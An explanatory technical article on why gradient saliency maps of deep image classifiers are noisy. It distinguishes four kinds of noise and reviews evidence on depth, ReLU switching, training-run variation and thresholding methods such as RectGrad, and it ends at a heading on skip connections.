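# Why gradient saliency maps are noisy in deep networks: the effects of depth, skip connections, downsampling and classifier heads

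## What is a gradient saliency map, and what counts as noise in it?

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a neural network's classification of an image is to each pixel. An image classifier takes in pixel values and produces one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The input gradient is the set of derivatives of one logit with respect to each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel alone grew slightly brighter. The saliency map shows the size of these derivatives as brightness.

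Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the method to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, where the score of an image I is w·I + b, so the size of each weight in w is the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image. For each colour pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among the red, green and blue derivatives. The maps carried information about where objects are. Combined with colour segmentation, and without object boxes in training, they located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry.

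Gradient saliency maps also look like static. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which made the problem widely known, showed bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Ordinary training still produces noisy maps, as a figure in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network.

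Calling the specks in a saliency map "noise" implies that they are errors, but they may encode real features of the network, a question that *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats as open. A more immediate problem is that researchers use the word for four different things: graininess from pixel to pixel, abrupt changes in the map between two nearly identical images, differences between the maps of two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and highlighted areas outside the object. A change to a network can reduce one of these while leaving the others alone or making them worse, so the claim that a design "adds noise" is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

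### From the score back to the pixels

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. Every layer has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the input gradient of a network with n layers below its final weights is a product:

∇S = w · Jₙ · Jₙ₋₁ · … · J₂ · J₁

Here w is the row of weights that the last layer uses to combine features into the score of the chosen class, and J₁ is the Jacobian of the first layer, which takes the pixels as input. Software computes the product from the left, multiplying w by Jₙ, then by Jₙ₋₁, and so on, so that it only has to store one vector at a time. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the resulting vector has 150,528 entries. Anything that makes the map noisy must do so through w or one of the Jacobians.

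In most convolutional networks, the Jacobian factors come from a few kinds of operation. A convolution slides a small filter across its input and records the weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. The outputs of one filter form a channel. In the backward pass, the gradient passes through the same filter, flipped. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and its backward pass keeps the gradient where the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The Jacobian of a convolution is therefore the same for every image, while the Jacobian of a ReLU contains ones and zeros whose pattern depends on the image.

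Networks also shrink the image as it passes through, using either pooling or stride. Pooling replaces each small patch of a channel with one number, its average or maximum. Average pooling spreads the returning gradient evenly over the patch, while max pooling sends all of it to the pixel that held the maximum. Stride is the step between neighbouring positions of a filter. With a stride of 2, the filter skips every other position, which halves the resolution.

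Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel so that its values have mean zero and unit variance over a batch of training images. After training, it uses stored statistics, so it multiplies the gradient in each channel by a fixed number.

A residual block wraps a few such layers, together a function F, in a skip connection, a path that carries the block's input around the block and adds it to the output:

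x′ = x + F(x), with Jacobian I + J(F)

The identity matrix I gives the gradient one route back that nothing inside the block alters. ResNets are stacks of these blocks.

The backbone of a network turns the image into features, and the head turns those features into class scores. In a ResNet, the head only averages each channel over the whole image and applies one linear layer. In the product above, w comes from the head, as do the first few Jacobians if the head has several layers. The head therefore determines the vector that is backpropagated through the backbone to the pixels.

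Why differentiate the logit, when the probability is what people read off? Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, give the reason in one line of algebra. With z for logits and p for probabilities, the gradient of the probability of class i is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ)

With two classes and a probability of 0.999 for the first, the gradient of that probability is 0.999 × 0.001 × (∇z₁ − ∇z₂). The whole map shrinks toward zero as the network becomes more confident, and it also depends on the gradients of the other classes' scores.

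### A two-layer network whose gradient jumps

The switching of a ReLU is easy to follow in a network small enough to compute by hand. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)

Let the logit be h₁ + 2h₂.

At the image (0.50, 0.49), the first unit receives 0.51 and is on, while the second receives −0.03 and is off. The logit is 0.51. Only the first unit passes gradient back, so the input gradient is (2, −1). Pixel 1 is brighter on the map, and brightening pixel 2 would lower the logit.

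Raising the second pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, moves the input to (0.50, 0.51). The first unit now receives 0.49 and the second receives 0.03, so both are on. The logit barely changes, to 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55, but the gradient becomes (2, −1) + 2 × (−1, 3) = (0, 5). On the map, pixel 1 is now black and pixel 2 is more than twice as bright as either pixel was before. Brightening pixel 2 would now raise the score instead of lowering it.

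Both gradients are correct. The logit is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the input, and its gradient is the slope of the piece that contains the image. The two images lie on adjacent pieces, so their gradients differ. This network has only two units that can switch, but a real network has millions, and a small change in the image moves the pre-activations of some of them across zero.

### Graininess across pixels

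Total variation is the plainest measure of graininess. It adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of pixels that are direct neighbours, horizontally and vertically:

TV(z) = Σ |z(a) − z(b)| over neighbouring pixels a and b

Scaling up a map's values increases its total variation even if its pattern stays the same. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, therefore first subtract each channel's mean and divide by the mean absolute value of what remains. They then average the result over channels.

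Two maps with the same sixteen numbers show what the measure picks up:

```
smooth       checkered
0 0 1 1      0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1      1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1      0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1      1 0 1 0
```

Both maps have a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean leaves values of ±0.5, and dividing by the mean absolute value turns these into ±1. A 4 by 4 grid has 24 neighbouring pairs. In the smooth map, only four pairs differ, each by 2, so the total variation is 8. In the checkered map, all 24 pairs differ by 2, so it is 48. If the sixteen values are shuffled at random, the total variation averages about 26. A regular grid pattern can therefore have a higher total variation than random noise, and a high total variation alone isn't enough to tell which of the two a map contains.

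Frequency measures can separate them. A Fourier transform splits a map into waves of different fineness, and its power spectrum S(ω) records how much of the map each spatial frequency ω accounts for. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, average the spectrum over all directions, scale it to sum to one, and take the mean frequency:

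EF = Σ ω · S(ω)

This is the expected frequency, and a higher value means a grainier map. Once we subtract the mean from each of the two small maps, the smooth one has all its power at one cycle per map width, so its expected frequency is 1. The checkered one has all its power at two cycles per map width in both directions, the finest pattern the grid can hold, so its expected frequency is 2√2, or about 2.8.

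Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, summarise the spectrum by its power/frequency slope instead. They average the amplitude at each frequency over all directions and over 1,000 images, then fit a straight line to the resulting curve and take its slope. A steep negative slope means that fine detail has little power, and a slope near zero means a grainy map.

All of these measures depend heavily on how the map is prepared. A gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 forms a checkerboard, but its magnitude is 1 everywhere, so the magnitude map has a total variation of zero. A few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile because otherwise the picture may come out almost black. Mehrpanah and colleagues go further and replace pixel values with values based on their ranks. It would be unwise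 to compare graininess figures from different studies unless the maps were prepared the same way.

### Instability between nearby inputs

The jump in the two-pixel network is the second kind of noise, which you can see only by comparing the maps of at least two images.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured it in the simplest setting they could devise: untrained networks with 200 ReLU units per layer and a single number as input. They computed the gradient g at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 and took its autocorrelation, the correlation between the gradient at one input and the gradient k steps further along:

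ρ(k) = Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ₊ₖ − ḡ) / Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the mean. White noise, in which every value is independent of the last, has an autocorrelation near zero at every step from the first onward. Brown noise, the path of a random walk, stays close to its previous value, so the autocorrelation falls off slowly. Deep networks without skip connections came out like white noise, which is what the name "shattered gradients" refers to.

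For their proofs Balduzzi and colleagues use a related quantity. They fix two inputs i and j and take the expectation E over all random draws of the weights:

R(i, j) = E[∇ᵢ ∇ⱼ] / √(E[∇ᵢ²] · E[∇ⱼ²])

A value of 1 means the gradients at the two inputs vary together from draw to draw, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Both quantities describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

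For trained networks, researchers more often ask how far the map can move. Max-sensitivity, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it, is the largest distance between the map at x and the map at any input within a radius r of x:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In the two-pixel network the gradients (2, −1) and (0, 5) are √40, or about 6.3, apart, for a step of 0.02. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on such movement for a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x) with a smooth activation function H:

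‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ is the curvature of the activation. If it is small everywhere, a small step can change the gradient only a little. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no finite curvature, so the bound does not limit how much the gradient can change.

### Variation between trained copies

Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. Two runs of the same recipe give two networks of about equal accuracy whose saliency maps for the same picture may have little in common. Woerl and colleagues measured by how much. For each image they take the mean map μ over many independently trained copies and the standard deviation σ at each pixel. The training-run signal-to-noise ratio is

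SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels.

In experiments published in 2023, they trained 30 copies each of several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the raw input gradient, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the part that changes from run to run was about twice as large as the part that stays the same. If two copies' maps deviate independently from the mean map, their cosine similarity is roughly SNR² / (1 + SNR²). This gives a similarity between 0.16 and 0.26, compared with 1 for identical maps.

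Later results are more encouraging, though they concern coarser maps. Grad-CAM, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, stops the gradient at a late convolutional layer, averages it per channel, and uses the averages to weight that layer's channels, which gives a blurry heat map. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image change. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports high agreement between Grad-CAM maps and a correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps, using ten random seeds per architecture. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise found that agreement between explanations on image datasets stayed stable even when the pool of near-equally accurate models varied a lot in size.

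The Grad-CAM results agree, since Woerl and colleagues also found it the steadiest method, with a ratio of 2.4 for an 18-layer ResNet on Imagenette. The LIME results are harder to reconcile. The correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4 by the conversion above, but Woerl and colleagues measured 1.0 or slightly less on the same dataset. Differences in the networks and tasks may fully explain the discrepancy. None of these later figures is for the raw input gradient, so the 2023 numbers are still the relevant ones there.

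As Woerl and colleagues point out, the ratio does not capture the structure of the variation. A low value could come from fine static that differs from run to run over the same bright region, which would be a nuisance. It could also come from one copy's map marking a dog's ear and another's marking its paw, in which case the two maps support different explanations of the data. They checked by eye and with a second measure, of structural similarity, and found cases of the second kind.

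### Attribution outside the object

The fourth use of "noise" is for brightness in the wrong place. The usual scores for it need some annotation of where the object is. The oldest, the pointing game, only checks whether the single brightest pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced this with the energy pointing game, which uses the whole map. In the form that *SS-CAM* (2020) gives, it is

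score = (sum of saliency inside the box) / (sum of saliency over the whole image)

A map of uniform brightness scores the share of the image that the box covers, so large objects flatter every method.

The grid pointing game does not need bounding boxes. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tile images of different classes into an n by n grid, feed the grid to the network, and compute the map for one class at a time. The localisation score is the positive attribution in the correct cell divided by the positive attribution in the whole grid. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for their 2 by 2 grids. They use only images that the network classifies with a probability of at least 0.99 when each is shown alone.

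A high share of saliency inside an object's bounding box is weak evidence that a map is less noisy, although *Score-CAM* interpreted its result of more than 60% that way. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the network relies partly on the road to recognise the car, a correct map has to show the road, which lies outside the box and lowers the map's score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) repeats the warning for current methods, noting that localisation is a proxy and that a faithful map will score lower when the classifier uses context.

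The grid only partly avoids this problem. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The logit for one breed also responds to the other dog because the two share low-level features, so attribution in the "wrong" cell may be accurate. Their stricter variant passes each cell through the network separately, so the other cells cannot influence the score. Low localisation is therefore decent evidence of noise in that variant, weaker evidence in the ordinary grid, and weakest with boxes in natural photographs.

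### Insertion and deletion

All the measures so far describe the map. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test it against the behaviour of the network, and their two scores are now standard. For the deletion score, one ranks the pixels from most to least salient, removes them in that order, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability collapses early and the area is small, so lower is better. The insertion score runs the other way. It starts from an image without the information, adds pixels in order of saliency, and takes the area under the rising curve, where higher is better. Muzellec and colleagues subtract one from the other to get a single figure for faithfulness:

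F = insertion − deletion

The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set them to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the content of small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the shape of the inserted region can itself affect the prediction. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. With either method, the half-deleted images are unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop more because the images are strange than because the missing pixels were important.

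Both scores depend only on how the pixels rank by saliency, so a speckled map can score better than a clean one.

### Why one network can score well and badly at once

In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every input. If the weights of neighbouring pixels alternate in sign, this gradient is a checkerboard, so the saliency map has the best possible stability across inputs but close to the worst spatial smoothness.

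Similarly, the training-run ratio can be high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones, because it counts anything the copies have in common as signal. If an architecture produces the same grid pattern in every copy's magnitude map, the grid raises the signal-to-noise ratio as well as total variation and expected frequency. If each copy instead produces a soft blob on a different part of the object, the maps look clean and localisation may be excellent, but the ratio is low.

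Measures of noise can disagree in trained networks too. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which shows the network slightly altered images chosen to raise its error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser. The Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the brightness, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But relative output stability, which measures the change in the map relative to the change in the logits, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). The maps were therefore less noisy by the first two measures and noisier by the third. The same trade-off appeared on the two other datasets they tried.

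Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) tested several attribution methods and found that some of the least stable, including one that multiplies the gradient by the input, were more faithful to the network. Sarpong and Commey describe the conflict as one between accuracy at a single input and average accuracy over nearby inputs.

The two-pixel network has both. At the first image, the gradient (2, −1) is exactly correct for a tiny step. For the step of 0.02 in the second pixel, it predicts that the logit falls by 0.02, but the logit rises by 0.04. The gradient at the second image, (0, 5), predicts a rise of 0.10. The average of the two gradients, (1, 2), correctly predicts the rise of 0.04, although it is not the true slope at either image. The choice of "clean" map among the three depends on the size of the change one wants to know about.

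Even insertion and deletion, which were designed as a pair, do not always agree. Herdt and colleagues replaced the stride-2 layers of trained ResNets with smoother layers that imitate them, then computed maps at hidden layers with DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient method. The new maps had lower total variation. Their insertion score was 2.14% higher on average (better), but their deletion score was 11.8% higher (worse). Herdt and colleagues think this is probably because strides make the original network depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, part of the grid pattern they removed accurately reflected how the original network worked.

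## Why do depth and nonlinearity scramble the gradient?

The jump in the two-pixel network is easier to generalise by counting paths than by multiplying Jacobians. A path starts at one pixel, runs through one unit in each layer and ends at the logit. Its path-weight is the product of the weights along it. The two-pixel network has four paths:

| Path | Path-weight | At (0.50, 0.49) | At (0.50, 0.51) |
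|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → logit | 2 × 1 = 2 | active | active |
| x₁ → h₂ → logit | −1 × 2 = −2 | inactive | active |
| x₂ → h₁ → logit | −1 × 1 = −1 | active | active |
| x₂ → h₂ → logit | 3 × 2 = 6 | inactive | active |

A path is active when every ReLU on it is on, and the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the path-weights of its active paths. At the first image, the sum is 2 for pixel 1 and −1 for pixel 2. At the second image, it is 2 − 2 = 0 for pixel 1 and −1 + 6 = 5 for pixel 2, the same jump as before.

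Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, write the same sum for networks of any depth:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ W_ρ · Γ_ρ(x), over all paths ρ from pixel i to the output

Here W_ρ is the path-weight and Γ_ρ(x) is the product of the derivatives of the nonlinearities along the path. In a ReLU network, Γ_ρ(x) is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise. The path-weights are the same for every image, so the image affects the gradient only by determining which paths are active.

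Depth alone therefore can't make the gradient jump. In a network without nonlinearities, every path is always active, so the gradient is the same at every image, however many layers the network has. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) reports a similar result for gradients with respect to the weights. The angle between these gradients at two similar inputs grows with the number of ReLU layers, but depth has no effect on it in linear networks.

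### Each layer halves the overlap

Suppose a network has L layers of N units, each image turns on half the units in each layer, and any two images share a quarter of the units in each layer, as they would if independent coin flips decided which units were on. Each pixel then has (N/2)^L active paths for each image, but only (N/4)^L are active for both. The fraction of one image's active paths that are also active for the other is (1/2)^L, so each added layer halves it.

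Balduzzi and colleagues turned this count into a theorem in 2017. They consider a fully connected network whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common way to initialise ReLU networks. The path-weights of two different paths are then uncorrelated, even if the paths differ in a single step. When one multiplies the gradients at two inputs and averages over all random draws of the weights, only the paths that are active at both inputs survive. Each of them contributes (2/N)^L, so

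E[∇ᵢ²] = (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1

E[∇ᵢ ∇ⱼ] = (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L

The correlation R(i, j) between the gradients is therefore 1/2^L. With 5 layers it is about 0.03, with 10 layers about 0.001, and with 20 layers about one in a million.

The theorem is about "typical" pairs of inputs, which share only half of their active units. Two nearly identical images share far more, but the same calculation applies. If the shared fraction of active units is s in each of L layers, the correlation is s^L. For example, if 100 of a layer's 200 units are on, and a small step in the input turns off five of these and turns on five others, then s is 0.95.

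| Layers | Typical pair (s = 0.5) | Nearby pair (s = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.36 |

Gradients at nearby inputs also lose their correlation exponentially, but much more slowly. In practice, the rate depends on how many units a small step switches on or off.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested how depth affects the gradient in networks with 200 units per layer, using 256 grid points spaced 0.016 apart as inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. As the input increases, units turn on one after another, and each adds its own random weight to the sum. The gradient is therefore a random walk, and its values at neighbouring inputs share almost all their terms. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, so even a step of 0.016 replaced most of the sum.

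Balduzzi and colleagues linked these jumps to the number of linear regions, the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear, because this number can grow exponentially with depth. However, it usually grows more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the total number of units. In their experiments with small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

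The two results are compatible because gradients can shatter without an exponential number of regions. In the example above, ten switches per layer make 200 switches in 20 layers, so the number of switches grows only linearly with depth, yet the correlation falls as 0.95^L. Each switch removes or adds all the paths through one unit, and the resulting loss of correlation compounds from layer to layer.

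### The theorem needs normalisation and random weights

The assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both of two inputs holds only on average, and only with batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalisation, this share rises with depth. By layer 50 of a plain network, each unit was either on for all inputs or off for all of them, and the units that were always on were effectively linear.

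The 1/2^L law is best read as applying to deep plain networks with normalisation. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) studies how the angle between two inputs shrinks toward zero as they pass through an untrained, fully connected ReLU network. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) points out that the "typical" pairs of inputs are common in networks with batch normalisation but not in networks without it. In unnormalised networks, the later layers therefore receive two nearly identical inputs and lower the correlation between the gradients much less than the theorem suggests.

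The law is also proved only for networks at initialisation, because the proof requires the weights to be independent of each other and of the data, and training makes them dependent. Balduzzi and colleagues extended the evidence from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, using batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs and networks of 2 to 50 layers with batch normalisation. They measured the effective rank of the input gradients, roughly the number of independent directions that the 256 gradients span, relative to that of pure noise. In plain networks, it rose quickly with depth. However, they compared gradients across different photographs, so the result does not show how much the gradient changes when one photograph changes slightly.

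Essafouri and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a trained network. Their model forecasts the weather over France an hour ahead, and it can forecast further by taking its own output as input. They computed the gradient of the predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to the wind at each grid point, then added random noise to the wind. This kind of noise opens new paths for the gradient. For example, a ReLU whose input is half a standard deviation below zero turns on in about 31% of the noisy copies. Max pooling adds to the effect because a noise spike can become the maximum of its patch, which moves the patch's whole gradient to the spike's position.

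Averaged over 100 weather events, the brightest point of the map moved by up to about 32 km, or 13 grid cells, for the one-hour forecast. For the five-hour forecast, where the gradient passes through the model five times, it moved by up to 115 km. The forecast changed by less than 1.5% in both cases. We would expect the larger shift at five hours if each pass replaces some of the active paths. But the brightest point can easily jump from place to place in any grainy map, and this model also contains attention layers, which redirect the gradient in other ways. The experiment shows that instability survives training, but it doesn't show that ReLU paths cause most of it.

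### Depth, width and nonlinearity in trained networks

Woerl and colleagues (2023) ran the most controlled study of architecture and training-run noise. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of small greyscale clothing pictures, because it is simple enough to train hundreds of networks on. Their smallest network had one convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and a linear classifier. They then added convolutional layers, up to four in total, varied the number of filters from 4 to 128, and switched the ReLUs and max pooling on or off. For every combination, they trained 20 networks from different random initial weights and computed the signal-to-noise ratio of the input gradient over the 12,000 validation images.

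Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding either ReLUs or max pooling sharply lowered the ratio, by about the same amount. Linear networks with one layer, or with two layers and average pooling, had the highest ratios by a large margin. Extra depth consistently lowered the ratio, while extra width raised it. Woerl and colleagues describe the gain from width as roughly proportional to the square root of the number of filters. Averaging over independent terms reduces noise at the same rate, and they suggest that wide networks reduce noise by averaging over more paths.

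Four layers is not deep, but the same study also compared ResNets at realistic depths, with 18 and 101 layers. The ratio fell from 0.59 in the shallower network to 0.44 in the deeper one on Imagenette, and from 0.56 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10. This is the same trend as in the small networks, but the two ResNets also differ in block design, so the small networks are the cleaner test of depth.

These results do not quite confirm that shattering occurs in trained networks. A linear network cannot shatter, because all its paths are always active, yet Woerl and colleagues found that linear networks with several layers were noisier from run to run than those with one. Their explanation is that training a multi-layer network is a non-convex problem, even without ReLUs, so different runs can settle on different solutions. They could not tell whether this or the amplification of small numerical differences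 matters more.

An experiment with the activation function supports the same conclusion. Woerl and colleagues trained a 19-layer network with softplus, a smooth curve that resembles a ReLU, in place of the ReLUs. Its ratio on Imagenette was 0.585, no better than that of the best ReLU network. Removing the ReLUs' kinks was therefore not enough to make the copies agree, although the network's max-pooling layers could still make its gradient jump.

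Woerl and colleagues also tested whether details of their training recipe had produced the noise, using 18-layer ResNets:

| Check | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Fast training with the Adam optimiser | 0.59 |
| Slower training with stochastic gradient descent | 0.79 |
| New random initial weights for each copy | 0.694 |
| The same initial weights for all copies | 0.830 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.694 |
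| Instance normalisation | 0.702 |

They call the first two results similar, but the ratio is a third higher with stochastic gradient descent, so the optimiser seems to matter. The noise exceeds the signal with both optimisers. The baseline for the other checks was 0.694 rather than 0.59 for the same architecture, so differences of about 0.1 between two sets of networks should probably not carry much weight.

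The most informative check fixed the initial weights, so the copies differed only in the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images. Squaring the ratios to compare variances shows that the noise relative to the signal fell from about 2.1 to 1.5, so roughly 70% of it remained. Woerl and colleagues call all of it "initialisation noise", which is therefore a somewhat misleading name for these networks.

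In other settings, the random seed can affect saliency more than the choice of training samples does. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to choose features from small tables of biological data on heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the chosen features overlapped no more than chance, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06. When the initial weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, the index was higher, at 0.13 to 0.30. This may be because training on thirteen samples can't move the weights very far from where they started.

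The normalisation check is a weak test of whether normalisation contributes to the noise. Instance normalisation rescales each channel within a single image rather than over a batch, but both methods centre the values and so keep units near the point where they switch on or off. A proper test would need a comparison with networks that have no normalisation.

### Depth need not make a map grainier

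Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of plain convolutional networks trained on Imagenette. They found that depth had little effect on the gradient's spatial power spectrum, from which the expected frequency is calculated.

These findings are compatible because the spectrum measures graininess, while Balduzzi and colleagues measured instability between inputs and Woerl and colleagues measured variation between training runs. If a network's gradient at each image were an independent random draw from the same collection of equally grainy maps, the correlation between inputs would be zero, but the spectrum would be the same for every image. If depth only makes the draws more independent, it lowers the correlation without changing the spectrum.

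In the path sum, two different pixels never share a path, because their paths differ in at least the first step. By the same argument that proves the theorem, the gradients at any two pixels of a random, fully connected network are uncorrelated, whether it has one layer or fifty. The map is already as grainy as white noise with one layer, so adding layers doesn't make it grainier. Convolutions and training do create correlations between neighbouring pixels, so this doesn't settle the question for real networks, but it shows that shattering and graininess aren't necessarily connected.

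The studies also differ in normalisation. Mehrpanah and colleagues left out batch normalisation in their depth experiments to isolate the effect of the ReLUs, and the case for shattering is much weaker without it. They connect their result to theory that predicts deep and shallow ReLU networks behave alike when they are very wide, but they advise caution in applying that theory to depth. Nobody appears to have measured all three kinds of noise on one set of trained networks of different depths, with and without normalisation. For now, the safest conclusion is that depth makes plain networks less consistent between runs and, at initialisation, between inputs, but has little effect on graininess in the one setting where researchers have tested it.

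### Do irrelevant features cause the noise?

Paths in the sum that start in the background of an image may be another source of noise. Such a path contributes to the map whenever its ReLUs are on, even if the features it carries have little to do with the class. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that this is the main cause, because networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass and gradient therefore flows back to them.

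In their first experiment, they covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class and barely affected the accuracy, but the saliency maps still highlighted it.

The experiment supports the hypothesis that training leaves paths from useless pixels open, but Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that saliency maps can be "untruthful". The patch never varied during training, so training did not make the network insensitive to it. Brightening one of the patch's pixels would change the logit, so the map is correct about the network.

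In a second experiment, they took 100 correctly classified images, marked the object in each, and blanked out parts of the hidden feature maps in random order. Blanking the object lowered the winning class's lead much more than blanking the background. Yet the network seemed to pass on background and object features about equally often. They judged this by looking at the feature maps, and left counting the activations to future work.

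Kim and colleagues also observed that the noise builds up with depth. In Inception v4, a deep ImageNet classifier, the gradient in the background was small near the output and grew toward the pixels. They therefore argued that one has to remove small values at every layer, because removing them from the finished map is too late.

Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass through each ReLU. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient that arrives at it from above. The ordinary rule passes R on if a > 0. RectGrad passes it on only if

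a · R > τ

where the threshold τ is a percentile of the products a · R in that layer, for example the 98th. The product estimates how much the unit adds to the class score. At the end, the method multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards anything negative.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with four units whose activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gradients arriving at them are 1, 10, −100 and 1000. The ordinary rule passes on the first three gradients and blocks the fourth, because that unit is off. The products of activation and gradient are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only the largest product exceeds the threshold, RectGrad keeps only the second unit. It drops the third, which has by far the largest influence on the score, because that influence is negative.

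The maps look much better. On CIFAR-10, RectGrad had lower total variation than every method that Kim and colleagues compared it with, and less of its attribution fell on the background. They also ran two tests that train new networks on altered images. One replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and the other replaces those it ranks lowest. Each gives a score for which lower is better:

| Ranking of pixels | Highest-ranked replaced | Lowest-ranked replaced |
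|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad did best in both tests, but in the first, multiplying the plain gradient by the input, without thresholds, gave most of the same improvement. The thresholds contributed much only in the second test. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) showed that multiplying by the input hides dark areas of an image even if they are highly relevant to the class, and recommended leaving out the multiplication.

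A more serious objection came from Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. Using VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, they computed maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes of the same image. These maps should differ if each explains its own class's score. The correlation between them was 0.44 for plain gradients and 0.99 for RectGrad. The RectGrad maps also hardly changed when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, layer by layer. Since RectGrad's maps depend so little on the class or the learned weights, they mostly reproduce the input image.

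Kim and colleagues had anticipated this worry. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that also discards negative gradients, was already known to have the problem, and RectGrad with a threshold of zero is Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input. They argued that higher thresholds avoid the problem, and showed that the maps changed when tiny alterations to an image changed the predicted class. But they judged those changes by eye, so the measurements by Khakzar and colleagues are stronger evidence.

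Khakzar and colleagues also tried a version that applies the threshold to the absolute value of a · R. In the example above, this version keeps the third unit. The correlation between classes fell to 0.72, and the brightest pixel landed on the right object in 59.5% of cases, against 51.2% for RectGrad and 52.7% for plain gradients. Kim and colleagues had considered and rejected this rule, partly because its maps often highlighted the background. RectGrad therefore produces cleaner maps but depends less on the network than this version does, so its low total variation is poor evidence that irrelevant features caused the noise.

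## Do skip connections add noise or remove it?

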